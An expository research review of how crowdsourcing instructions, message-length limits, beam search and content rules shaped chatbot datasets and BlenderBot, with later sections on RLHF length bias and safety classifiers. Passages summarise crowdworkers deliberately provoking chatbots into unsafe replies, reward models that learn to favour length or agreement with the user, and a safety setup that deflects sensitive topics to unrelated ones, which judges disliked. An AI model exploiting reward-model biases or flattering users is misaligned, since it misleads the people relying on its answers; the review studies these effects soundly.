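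Most of the 14 datasets consist of questions with right answers, and none is casual conversation. ClariQ comes closest, with questions a program might ask someone whose request was unclear. Casual conversation has no right answers to score a chatbot against, so the harm would be different. A chatbot trained on repetitive messages would repeat them rather than fail at a particular task.

### What people talk about when told only to talk

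Instructions can also influence data by leaving something out. Doğruöz and Skantze studied conversations from tests of Meena, Google's rival to BlenderBot, in which crowdworkers had no instructions about a topic or purpose. Two annotators sorted the conversations using a list of 39 kinds of everyday talk that earlier researchers had compiled from students' diaries. The list includes gossip, complaining, making plans, breaking bad news and asking a favor.

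Both annotators chose small talk as the main label for 44 of 50 conversations between a person and the chatbot. They also chose it for 49 of 50 conversations between two people, who had mostly the same instructions as the people talking to the chatbot. Doğruöz and Skantze conclude that the small talk resulted from how the conversations were arranged, not from people expecting a chatbot to manage nothing else.

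This is persuasive, but the participants did not only lack instructions. They were also strangers who would probably never talk again, and their conversation was short. The study had no comparison group of strangers who were given a purpose. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, think that conversation instructions "will clearly have large effects", and contrast PersonaChat's request to get to know each other with Wizard of Wikipedia's knowledgeable conversations. They did not test this either.

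Doğruöz and Skantze also gave conversations a purpose. They told one tester to try 16 of the 39 kinds of talk with BlenderBot and with another person, and to keep to the purpose even if the replies made no sense. When the tester proposed deciding together how to spend 1,000 dollars, BlenderBot answered, "That sounds like a good idea. Do you have any hobbies?"

That question is reasonable for two strangers told to get to know each other, as PersonaChat's workers were. The researchers suggest the chatbot may have been trained mostly on small talk, but they acknowledge that it may just be bad at sticking to any purpose.

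The judges' ratings don't help to decide between these explanations. On a scale where 3 meant a definite preference for the human partner and −3 a definite preference for BlenderBot, the average was 1.9 across all 16 kinds of talk and 1.8 for small talk. If small talk had been BlenderBot's strength, it should have come much closer to the human there. The test included only one pair of conversations of each kind, so a larger one might still find a difference.

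A follow-up paper, *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023), argues more broadly that people need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and circumstances, for many kinds of conversation. Developers who want a chatbot to talk about anything tend to remove all context and ask people to "just chat", which, according to the paper, leaves people with very little to talk about.

### Two versions of the same instructions

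Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to try to get unsafe replies from chatbots. They used two versions of the instructions, which gave different advice on how to approach the conversation. They estimated the effect of the change with a statistical model that also accounted for which chatbot a worker talked to and how much experience the worker had with the task.

Workers with the new instructions wrote fewer unacceptable messages, and the chatbots produced more unacceptable replies. The coefficient for the workers' messages was −0.36, which multiplies the odds of an unacceptable message by $e^{-0.36} \approx 0.70$, a reduction of about 30%.

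The size of the effect on the chatbots' replies depended on who judged them. When the workers in the conversation rated the replies, the coefficient was 0.70, which doubles the odds of an unacceptable reply. When other people checked the replies afterward, it was 0.19, which raises the odds by about 21%. The new instructions may have changed what workers regarded as unacceptable, as well as what they wrote.

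The researchers describe replacing one version of the instructions with the other and do not say that they assigned them at random, so something else may have changed in the meantime. The difference in the chatbots' replies also came from what people wrote to them in live conversation, not from training. But the researchers later trained safety classifiers on these conversations, so the choice of instructions influenced what those classifiers learned from.

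### Could something else explain the patterns?

The main alternative explanation is that the patterns come from the workers rather than the instructions. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, investigated how a dataset can reflect the habits of the people who write it. If the same people wrote the training and test examples, a model may look better than it is. This is a serious possibility for the listeners' messages in EmpatheticDialogues.

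If workers' habits are responsible, people with the same instructions should write differently from each other, whereas if the instructions are responsible, the same people should write differently when the instructions change. Xu and colleagues found signs of both. Apart from the effect of the new instructions, workers became more successful with practice. Those who went on to do the task many times were also not typical, since they had done better than others from their first attempt.

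The effect of pay is harder to assess because none of these studies varied it. Payment by the task encourages short conversations, and it also gives people a reason to imitate an example instead of thinking of something new. Pay may therefore strengthen the effect of instructions without being a separate cause. But it can't fully explain the copying, because the graduate students in Parmar and colleagues' study also followed the examples, and they were presumably not paid by the task.

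The subject of a task also explains some patterns, as the theater bookings and the questions about duration show. It would explain much of the talk about pets and hobbies in PersonaChat too, because strangers often discuss them. To demonstrate instruction bias, one therefore needs to know both how often a pattern occurs and how often it would have occurred without the instructions.

Finally, a chatbot's habits may not come from the data. A generative model turns its probabilities into a reply through a procedure called decoding. Smith, Hsu and colleagues note that changing this procedure can greatly change how people rate a chatbot while its perplexity stays almost the same. BlenderBot's developers attributed most of its overused phrases to decoding. This explanation does not apply to CCPE-M, where the programs only chose labels. For chatbots that write replies, the influence of decoding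 is a good reason to check how often the workers used a chatbot's frequent phrases before inferring much from them.

### Wording and preference labels since 2025

Instructions still matter for newer models, although people now often judge text instead of writing it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's possible outputs by some criterion. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then adjust the original model to score higher. The wording of the criterion could affect every later step.

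*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used random assignment to test whether instructions shape the data and the model, but with routes on a grid instead of text. Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle gained and lost points, then watched pairs of short routes and chose one from each. A program then estimated the game's scoring system from their choices.

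To do this, the program has to assume something about how people choose. One common assumption is that they compare the points each route collects. If the totals are $G_1$ and $G_2$, the probability of choosing the first route is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}$$

Suppose that each move loses a point, each coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. A three-move route that picks up two coins scores −1. Another three-move route that heads straight for the goal, but doesn't reach it yet or pick up any coins, scores −3. The formula gives the first route an 88% chance of being chosen. People who care about good decisions would choose the second, so a program that assumed they were counting points would draw the wrong conclusion.

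The researchers varied only the question, showing each of three groups of nine people one version: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift toward counting points. The one about decision-making produced a smaller shift that could be chance. With both new questions, the program more often learned a scoring system that led to near-optimal play.

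This is the only one of these experiments that randomly assigned the wording and followed its effect through to a trained model. However, the groups were very small, and the participants already knew the scoring rules, which people judging a chatbot's reply do not. Training people to judge in a particular way had a stronger effect than rewording the question, but it did not always help the model. People who had learned to count points made choices that fitted the formula better, yet the model learned the scoring rules poorly.

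Such effects are hard to predict, as a follow-up in a game with an element of chance shows. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people a question meant to make them consider where a route would leave them. It had no significant effect of that kind, but it significantly shifted their choices toward judging the quality of the decisions, which was the purpose of a different question.

People may be easiest to steer when they have no firm opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer questions without holding a view, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They accept that many comparisons are easy because one reply is plainly better, but they see a problem with vague criteria such as "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another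 emotionally supportive.

Removing the least consistent raters from two existing datasets changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This does not isolate the effect of wording, since raters can be inconsistent for other reasons, such as boredom. But it suggests that many verdicts are close enough for a modest influence to change them.

Suggested answers have a similar effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers anchored on a language model's suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous labeling task, much as some BlendedSkillTalk workers reused the replies that software offered them.

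Raters' own tastes, and not only their instructions, can bias preference labels. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that raters prefer certain words, too slightly to notice in any one judgment, and that training on many judgments makes the model overuse those words. If so, a model would overuse some words even if the instructions were perfectly neutral.

### How to write better instructions

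The simplest remedy is to show workers no examples, which clearly increased the variety of what students wrote in Parmar and colleagues' study. But those students already knew what a language task looks like. Crowdworkers may need an example to understand what to do, and without one they might make a wider range of mistakes.

Parmar and colleagues instead recommend more varied examples. Designers could paraphrase the examples automatically, or show each new worker a random selection from a growing pool of earlier workers' contributions. Adding examples may not be enough. ClariQ's instructions had 18, more than twice the average, and the pattern still appeared more often in its workers' writing than in the examples. A pool of earlier contributions could also pass on the first workers' habits unless someone chooses the examples for variety. If PersonaChat had used either method, most of its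 workers would never have seen the example persona of a vegetarian whose father worked for Ford.

They also advise researchers to look for repeated patterns during collection, when the instructions are still easy to change, and to report a model's performance separately on items with and without the pattern. Taskmaster-1's designers went further by writing two sets of guidelines from the start. This makes the influence of each set measurable and the combined data less lopsided, though it does not remove the influence.

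Hansen and Søgaard's thesaurus method works on existing data, but they do not present it as a solution. It would be awkward for a chatbot, which might learn to say it "gets a kick out of" *Terminator 2*. It also helps only with word choice, since replacing "like" cannot turn small talk into an argument or a request for help.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking preference labels by repeating some items later, asking the same thing in different words, and varying the order. Answers that change with the wording would then carry less weight. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) recommends comparing several reasonable task designs when language models do the labeling, because repeating one design gives false reassurance. On 3,000 tweets, the typical agreement score (1 is perfect) was 0.91 when the design stayed the same and 0.76 when it changed. The models' labels varied more across designs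 than human labels did across five versions of the instructions.

Doğruöz and Skantze, whose advice is the most relevant to casual conversation, want researchers either to call these programs "small talk chatbots" or to test them on a wider range of conversations, giving testers a situation and clear instructions for each. More specific instructions would bring their own biases, but readers would at least know what the people in the conversation were trying to do.

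## What did limits on length do to the chatbots?

With its original settings, BlenderBot wrote replies about half as long as the messages people write to each other. The procedure it used to choose its words seems to have mattered more than the length limits in the crowdsourcing software. Those limits applied to some of the messages BlenderBot learned from, and they probably shortened its training data.

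### How the limits compare

| Dataset | Limit per message | Length of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 15 words | At least 6 to 8 messages from each person |
| EmpatheticDialogues | None stated | 4 to 8 messages in total |
| BlendedSkillTalk | 30 words | No limit stated; 11.2 messages on average |

The reasons that Zhang and colleagues gave for keeping persona sentences short, boredom among workers and difficulty for machines, could apply to messages too.

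PersonaChat's messages average 11.9 words, according to Xu and colleagues, so many must have come close to the 15-word limit. In Multi-Session Chat, workers played the same characters in later meetings, and messages averaged 21.4 words over three sessions, even though the first session was an existing PersonaChat conversation. Xu and colleagues describe no such limit for the new sessions. This suggests that the limit made PersonaChat's messages much shorter, although people who are catching up may also have more to say than strangers.

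### How beam search writes a reply

BlenderBot turned its probabilities into replies with a decoding procedure called beam search. *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov, Miller and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure in detail. With a beam size of 10, beam search works roughly as follows.

1. The program starts with an empty reply and scores every token that could come first. BlenderBot had about 8,000 tokens to choose from, including a special one that ends the reply.
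2. It keeps the ten most probable openings and discards the rest.
3. It extends each of the ten with every possible token, which gives about 80,000 candidates, and again keeps the best ten.
4. Whenever one of these candidates ends with the end token, the program sets it aside as finished.
5. Once there are enough finished replies, or the search reaches a maximum length, the program returns the finished reply with the highest score.

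A reply's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Every probability is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and each extra token lowers the score. Suppose a five-token reply has a probability of 0.5 at each token, and a 15-token reply has 0.7. The short reply scores higher because its total probability is 3.1%, compared with 0.5% for the long one, even though the long one is more predictable token by token.

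*Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) describes one common remedy, dividing the score by the number of tokens. The long reply in the example would then score higher, at −0.36 against −0.69. Roller and colleagues tried a blunter method, a minimum length. The program forbids the end token until a reply reaches the minimum, so the search has to continue with its best unfinished replies.

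### What happened when BlenderBot had to write more

Roller and colleagues tested several minimum message lengths on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of the chatbot. The chatbot talked to itself under each setting, and judges chose between one of those conversations and one produced with no minimum. In two of the tests, a classifier trained on human conversations predicted how long the next message should be, and the program used that prediction to set the minimum.

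| Minimum length in tokens | Judges who preferred it to no minimum |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 40 | 82% |
| Predicted: 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 69% |
| Predicted: 10, 20, 30 or 40 | 81% |

The researchers chose a minimum of 20, which was simpler than predicting a length for each message. They did not compare the minimums with each other, and with about 140 judgments per test, the scores of 81%, 82% and 83% are effectively the same.

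The minimum also made a large difference in conversations with people. These are the 2020 preprint's results for the same model with and without the minimum.

| | No minimum | Minimum of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply | 9.5 tokens | 21.3 tokens |
| Average message from the human partner | 11.3 tokens | 16.3 tokens |
| Judges who preferred it to Google's Meena | 50% | 75% |
| Judges who found it more human than Meena | 46% | 65% |
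| Judges who preferred it to a human speaker | 21% | 49% |

Messages between two people averaged 18.0 tokens. BlenderBot's averaged 21.3, so it usually stopped almost as soon as the minimum length allowed. Its partners wrote more too, and Roller and colleagues suggest that people make more effort when a conversation interests them. The partners may also just have been matching the length of BlenderBot's messages.

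The ranking of two kinds of chatbot reversed when the minimum was added. In an early test without it, judges preferred a retrieval model to the smallest generative version of BlenderBot by 67% to 33%. Once the generative version had to write at least 20 tokens, judges preferred it by 71% to 29%. The first test used chatbots talking to themselves and the second used conversations with people, so the minimum may not explain the whole change. Retrieval models repeat sentences that crowdworkers wrote, so beam search can't shorten their replies.

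The minimum length rule remained in use after the original BlenderBot. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022) describes a later chatbot that could search the internet and had to write at least 20 tokens per reply in human tests.

### Was it the word limit or the search?

The 15-word limit can't account for replies as short as BlenderBot's, which averaged 9.5 tokens. That is at most nine or ten words, since some tokens are only parts of words. Of BlenderBot's four fine-tuning datasets, only PersonaChat had the limit, and a chatbot that copied only PersonaChat would still write about 12 words per message. Wizard of Wikipedia, the largest of the four, averages 19.7. The three datasets for which Xu and colleagues give averages come to about 16 when weighted by size.

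Google's Meena is further evidence of this. Its replies averaged only 10.4 tokens, even though it had not trained on these crowdsourced datasets. Meena generated several replies at random and picked the most probable one, so its method, like beam search, favored probable replies.

*Retrieve and Refine* (Weston, Dinan and Miller, 2018) reports a smaller gap, using only messages from the competition version of PersonaChat. People averaged 13.0 words, a retrieval model 13.1 and a generative model 11.7. The generative model's replies had 26% fewer characters than people's, so it also used shorter words. The retrieval model repeats sentences the workers wrote, so its replies can closely match theirs in length. Roller and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that beam search shortens replies, but Kulikov and colleagues list it among those that used greedy search, which keeps only one unfinished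 reply at a time.

The best evidence on search comes from machine translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a slow search that always finds a model's most probable translation. That translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 sentences. Yet beam search with a beam size of 10 produced translations of about the right length. Stopping immediately is rarely among the ten most probable first steps, so beam search usually discards the empty translation at the start. Larger beams discard fewer candidates and produce shorter translations.

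Beam search doesn't always make text too short. In *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022), its output became shorter and duller as the input constrained it less. Almost nothing determines how long a chat reply should be, whereas the length of a translation depends largely on the original sentence.

*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) came closer to separating the effects of the model from those of the search. Eikema and Aziz drew random translations from their models, choosing each word according to its probability, and compared them with human translations and beam search output. The random translations were roughly the right length, while beam search usually produced shorter ones. The models had therefore learned how long translations should be, and the search was making them shorter.

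Something similar probably happened to BlenderBot, and the word limit may have made it worse, because it left PersonaChat with no long messages. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) found that translation models trained on few long sentences overestimate the probability of short ones, and that beam search does badly on long sentences as a result.

A proper test would randomly assign workers to PersonaChat's task with or without the 15-word limit, then train identical models on the two sets of conversations. Each model would answer the same messages twice, once by random sampling and once by beam search with no minimum length. Comparing the lengths of the two models' random samples would show the effect of the word limit, and comparing each model's sampled replies with its beam-search replies would show the effect of the search. If beam search shortened replies more in the model trained with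 the limit, the two causes would be reinforcing each other.

Roller and colleagues released their models, so part of this test needs no new data. They compared beam search with sampling and found that judges rated the two about equally engaging, but they did not report how long the sampled replies were.

### What short conversations leave out

Requiring longer replies does not teach a chatbot to sustain a longer conversation. Xu and colleagues note that PersonaChat's speakers rarely get past superficial subjects because they have too few turns. Each pair of workers had about ten persona sentences between them and usually exchanged about 15 messages, so to mention everything they would have had to bring up a new fact every message and a half. Conversations at that pace are good practice for changing the subject, but not for returning to an earlier one or asking several questions about the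 same one.

In EmpatheticDialogues, a listener who makes a suggestion in the second and usually last message never finds out whether it was any use.

None of these datasets shows how to resume a conversation either. When people start a later session, they often ask about something they discussed before. Xu and colleagues found that BlenderBot's perplexity was 12.9 on the opening messages of later sessions, compared with 9.0 on first meetings. Fine-tuning on Multi-Session Chat lowered the 12.9 to 9.0, even when the model could still read only 128 tokens.

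That 128-token limit on memory was a separate problem, which longer training conversations alone would not have fixed. BlenderBot averaged 21.3 tokens per message and its partner 16.3, so 128 tokens covered about seven messages. By the end of a 14-message chat, the model no longer had access to the first half.

It is hard to show that people notice when chatbots repeat themselves or forget what was said. Roller and colleagues collected 100 conversations of 28 messages and compared the second halves with ordinary 14-message chats. Judges had no significant preference. The researchers suspected that the conversations were still too short to reveal these problems, or that judges needed to see both halves to notice them.

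### Why later models became wordy

Newer language models are more often criticized for writing too much. Much of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score highly on a reward model built from people's preferences. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how this training affected response length in three settings, only the first of which used human raters.

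| Setting and source of preferences | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human raters | 55.7% | 100 tokens | 230 tokens |
| Technical questions, website votes | 59.6% | 203 tokens | 257 tokens |
| Assistant dialogues, automatic labels | 63.1% | 59 tokens | 94 tokens |

Raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but training more than doubled the length of answers. It amplified the preference because the reward model learned to rely on length, and the language model was then trained to maximize the reward model's score. On the general questions, that score correlated with length at 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained.

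Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the general questions, the resulting model beat the original in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the model trained with the real reward (58%). The judges were language models, which may be biased toward longer answers. But length alone was not enough to win, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that training a model for length while keeping it close to the original leads to more descriptive answers.

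People may have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that thorough explanations tend to be longer and that users sometimes ask for detail. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) warns that long answers are more likely to contain errors, which raters may miss.

The contrast with crowdsourced chat also makes sense because PersonaChat's workers had to type every word, and the software limited how much they could write. Raters only have to read, and an extra paragraph takes them little effort. BlenderBot's judges were readers too, so length may account for part of their 83% preference. They can't have preferred ever longer replies, though, since a minimum of 40 tokens did no better than one of 20.

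Developers have tried to correct the bias toward longer answers since at least 2024, when *ChatGLM-RLHF* described balancing the training pairs so that the longer answer was preferred in about half of them. Singhal and colleagues had mixed results with a similar method. On technical questions it produced shorter answers that judges preferred, but on general questions the reward model predicted people's preferences barely better than chance.

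By 2026 the bias toward longer answers was less uniform. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that in one collection of human preferences, the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem. An older model succeeded 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. On these problems, at least, the bias had reversed in four newer models, which all did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them succeeded 81.2% of the time with concise solutions and 56.2% with wordy ones.

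Some newer methods avoid rewarding length. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores an answer by how well another model can reconstruct the original request from it, so padding helps only if it is relevant. Training with this reward improved results without making answers noticeably longer. However, all the tests had answers that a program could check, which casual conversation does not.

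Researchers still treat length as an open problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduced a test of whether reward models can recognize when people prefer a shorter answer, using real votes in which people rejected an answer at least 1.3 times as long as the one they chose. Corrections for length can also go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two such corrections more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people wanted the longer answer. It also argues that correcting one bias at a time can push training toward others, such as agreeing with the user.

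## What happens when workers are told to avoid offence, controversy and taking sides?

Unlike a length limit, which affects every message, a rule about content works mainly through the messages that workers decide not to write, and those leave no trace in the data. Rules against being offensive, raising contested subjects and taking sides are easy to confuse, but a worker can break any one of them without breaking the other two. Insulting someone's cooking is offensive but hardly controversial. Politely asking what a stranger thinks about abortion raises a contested subject without taking a side, and the stranger who politely gives an opinion takes a side without having raised the subject.

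### Which rules did the workers have?

There is evidence only that workers were told to avoid offence. Roller and colleagues write that workers on all four of the BST tasks were explicitly told not to use toxic or biased language, and Xu and colleagues mention a similar instruction for ConvAI2. Neither paper gives the wording. PersonaChat's designers quoted several of their other instructions but did not mention this one. For Wizard of Wikipedia, at least, researchers can look for the wording in the collection scripts, which Dinan and colleagues left in an older release of ParlAI.

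Roller and colleagues probably used "biased" to mean prejudiced against groups of people, since they go on to discuss gender bias, though the word could also be read as a ban on political opinions.

For BlendedSkillTalk, Smith and colleagues used a safety classifier as well as the instruction, so an offensive message could enter the dataset only if the classifier missed it. Such filters can also remove harmless messages. Xu and colleagues note that widely used hate-speech datasets associate features of African American English with toxicity, so a classifier trained on them may penalize people for their dialect. Offensiveness is also subjective and depends on a community's norms, as Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) argue in *SAFETYKIT*.

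The papers that introduced PersonaChat, EmpatheticDialogues and BlendedSkillTalk report no instructions to avoid contested subjects or stay neutral. In some ways the tasks called for taking sides, since a persona is largely a list of likes and dislikes, and an empathetic listener who hears about a quarrel will usually sympathize with the person telling the story.

Even so, the tasks gave people little reason to talk about politics. PersonaChat's workers were strangers getting to know each other, and Wizard of Wikipedia took its topics from PersonaChat's personas. When Xu and colleagues wanted conversations about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex, they paid pairs of workers to discuss those subjects and collected 131 conversations. If BlenderBot's crowdworker conversations contained few political arguments, the design of the tasks is enough to explain it.

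### Offensive replies before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on the BST tasks made BlenderBot's smallest version much less likely to write replies that a classifier flagged as unsafe, and a larger version improved similarly. The table shows the share of replies flagged, with human replies for comparison.

| Source of reply | Reddit openings | ConvAI2 openings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.5% | 3.8% |
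| 90 million parameters, Reddit only | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| 90 million parameters, fine-tuned | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, Reddit only | 19.3% | 8.1% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 10.0% | 1.8% |

The first three rows are from Roller and colleagues, and the last two are from Xu and colleagues. A model thirty times larger was about as likely to be offensive on Reddit as the small one.

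On ConvAI2 openings, the fine-tuned models were flagged less often than the workers whose conversations they had learned from, possibly because the search for probable replies avoids unusual words, including rude ones. Roller and colleagues also checked replies against a list of banned words. On Reddit openings, these words appeared in 12.9% of people's replies and 4.4% of the small Reddit-only model's. The classifier flagged the two almost equally often, so the model had apparently learned to be unpleasant using ordinary words.

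We don't know how much of the improvement is due to the instruction not to be offensive, because nobody collected the same conversations without it. Even without the instruction, two strangers discussing their cats have little reason to insult each other. The classifier also suits this setting unusually well. According to *Assessing Political Prudence of Open-domain Chatbots* (Bang, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the classifier's developers defined an offensive message as one that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online, which is almost the situation in PersonaChat.

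### Why clean conversations were not enough

Xu and colleagues also tested the chatbots on 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each model wrote the next reply, and three people judged whether it was acceptable. The advantage of fine-tuning disappeared in this test. The fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot gave an acceptable reply 55.0% of the time and the Reddit-only version 57.2%, a difference of four replies.

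Roller and colleagues had expected trouble of this kind, because generative models tend to copy what is already in the conversation, so a hostile message makes a hostile reply more likely. The clean data could not correct this. When both people in a conversation obey a rule against offensive language, neither has to respond to abuse, so the model had only Reddit from which to learn how to handle rudeness well.

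Chatbots need those examples more than people do. Xu and colleagues cite one study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person. They also cite studies suggesting that one in ten conversations with a chatbot may include unprovoked abuse.

Filtering the Reddit data helped somewhat. Xu and colleagues trained small models on data filtered in two ways. Removing each message that looked unsafe, or that followed one that did, cut the share of flagged replies from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing every author who was often offensive cut it only to 11.1%, even though it discarded 70% of the data, compared with 30% for the first method. Much of the offensive material evidently came from people who were usually civil. But filtered data still has no examples of people dealing with insults.

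Blocking certain words while the model generated its replies had even less effect. On Reddit openings, the share of flagged replies fell from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list of banned words and to 7.9% with another.

### Changing the subject

Xu and colleagues got better results by adding a separate classifier that checked both the person's messages and the chatbot's proposed replies. If it flagged either, the program discarded the reply and suggested a new topic. For example, when a person described going to the park to steal things, the chatbot suggested talking about Cheetos. The program chose each new topic at random from 1,087 Wizard of Wikipedia topics that the researchers considered safe.

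They then trained a second classifier to detect sensitive topics, even when people discussed them politely. They chose politics, religion, drug use, medical advice, and a combined category for sexual content and relationships. Some of these topics divide people, and on others a chatbot could do harm by giving bad advice. The available training data also influenced the choice, because the classifier learned from Reddit threads labeled by forum, so a thread from a religious forum counted as religion whatever it was about.

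The classifier worked well for politics and religion, with F1 scores of about 88 out of 100, but it missed two-thirds of the messages about sex and relationships. The researchers suspect this is because people in explicit Reddit forums write differently from how strangers talk about dating.

The ordinary safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of the messages in these sensitive conversations. Offensiveness and controversy are mostly separate problems, so a rule against one does little to prevent the other.

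The next table compares BlenderBot with and without these classifiers. The third column shows whether judges would prefer to talk to each version or to the unprotected BlenderBot. The last column shows how often the chatbot changed the subject in the same ordinary conversations.

| Added classifier | Acceptable replies under provocation | Judges who preferred it to plain BlenderBot | Replies that changed the subject |
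|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Safety | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Safety and sensitive topics | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Safety, trained on provocations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same and sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

Avoiding sensitive topics seems to have a clear drawback, since judges preferred the unprotected chatbot by 63% to 37%, the only significant difference in the column. Xu and colleagues suggest that the protected chatbot changed the subject too often, and preferred to rely on the safety classifier.

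But the fourth row makes this explanation doubtful. With both classifiers, the chatbot changed the subject just as often, in 8.0% of its replies, and judges liked it as much as the original. The researchers could not explain the difference. Frequent changes of subject may annoy people, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

The safety scores are also easier to achieve than they look. A chatbot that always replied by proposing a new topic would probably score close to 100%, since judges were asked only whether the reply was acceptable.

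Xu and colleagues also tried to do without the separate classifier by replacing unsafe exchanges in the training data with either a bland apology or a change of subject, so that the model would learn when to respond that way. Judges preferred BlenderBot to the apologizing version by 60% to 40%, while the version trained to change the subject did about as well as BlenderBot. The researchers concluded that a new topic is more engaging than an apology. But by their own count, that version changed the subject 0.0% of the time in those conversations, so topic changes can hardly explain why it did better than the apologizing version.

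A third version, trained this way from the beginning, changed the subject too often. It did so in response to 97.2% of Reddit openings, but only 0.4% of ConvAI2 openings. It seems to have learned to change the subject whenever an opening resembled Reddit, much as an earlier model had learned to talk about personal matters whenever a persona was present. Even so, it gave acceptable replies to only 68.3% of the provocations.

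### Teaching a chatbot to answer

Someone who asks a medical question and gets a reply about Cheetos isn't helped, and someone who says something cruel hears no objection. The alternative is to teach chatbots to respond to difficult messages.

Research on abusive users does not clearly favor one kind of response. In one comparison that Xu and colleagues describe, people enjoyed talking to a chatbot more when it answered abuse apologetically and with some emotion than when it dodged or retaliated. In another, on a chatbot open to the public, dodging the remark and addressing the person by name worked best at preventing further abuse, better than asking why they had said it, confronting them or sympathizing. The details of the two studies differed too much for a direct comparison. One also measured enjoyment and the other further abuse, and a reply that people enjoy does not necessarily discourage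 abuse.

The most ambitious attempt to supply the missing examples was *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of about 58,000 conversations. The language model GPT-3 helped produce the problematic remarks, and crowdworkers wrote replies meant to lead the other speaker toward better behavior instead of ending the discussion. They based these replies on "rules of thumb", short statements of what people generally consider right or wrong. In tests, a chatbot trained on the conversations gave more socially acceptable replies than other chatbots of the time.

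Rules of thumb fill a gap that the earlier instructions left, but they are moral judgments, so using them is not neutral. Few people would object to a rule against stealing from strangers in a park. Other rules, such as those about family duties or drinking, would depend a good deal on who wrote them.

### Polite and partisan

Bang and colleagues wanted chatbots to discuss politics without taking sides. They called this "political prudence" and defined it as being safe (not offensive or hostile) and neutral (neither for nor against a political position).

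They tested six chatbots on 458 neutral prompts, such as a suggestion to talk about a politician, and 545 biased ones, such as a statement that the politician had done the best job. The prompts combined sentence templates with the names of 50 well-known American politicians, contested topics such as abortion, and statements of belief from online political quizzes.

Three programs scored the replies. One checked for hyper-partisan language and another for offensive language. The third, used only for the biased prompts, checked whether the reply agreed or disagreed with the user, and both counted as slanted.

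| Chatbot | Partisan, neutral prompts | Offensive, neutral prompts | Partisan, biased prompts | Offensive, biased prompts | Slanted, biased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 58.1% | 30.1% | 73.8% | 30.8% | 69.3% |
| Trained on EmpatheticDialogues | 67.9% | 19.0% | 68.4% | 8.6% | 34.5% |
| Trained on PersonaChat | 73.6% | 5.4% | 76.2% | 8.6% | 30.7% |
| Trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | 35.4% | 10.7% | 38.9% | 11.6% | 20.2% |
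| BlenderBot | 46.3% | 6.6% | 47.9% | 7.5% | 16.6% |
| BlenderBot with Wikipedia facts | 15.1% | 1.1% | 16.2% | 2.2% | 8.8% |

The PersonaChat chatbot was rarely offensive but had the highest partisan scores. It was DialoGPT fine-tuned on PersonaChat, so the first and third rows roughly compare the model before and after fine-tuning. On neutral prompts, fine-tuning cut offensive replies from 30.1% to 5.4% but raised partisan ones from 58.1% to 73.6%. One would expect this if workers had a rule against offensive language but none against taking sides.

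I would not lean too heavily on the partisan scores, however.

The program that produced these scores was trained on news articles, and its accuracy on those was moderate (an F1 score of 76.5). A short, informal chat message may look unlike neutral journalism whatever its politics. The two chatbots with the most encyclopedic style, the one trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and the one quoting Wikipedia, had the lowest scores. The third measure does not depend on journalistic style, and on that measure the PersonaChat chatbot took a side in 30.7% of its replies, compared with 69.3% for DialoGPT. Bang and colleagues suspect that DialoGPT often just repeated what the user had said.

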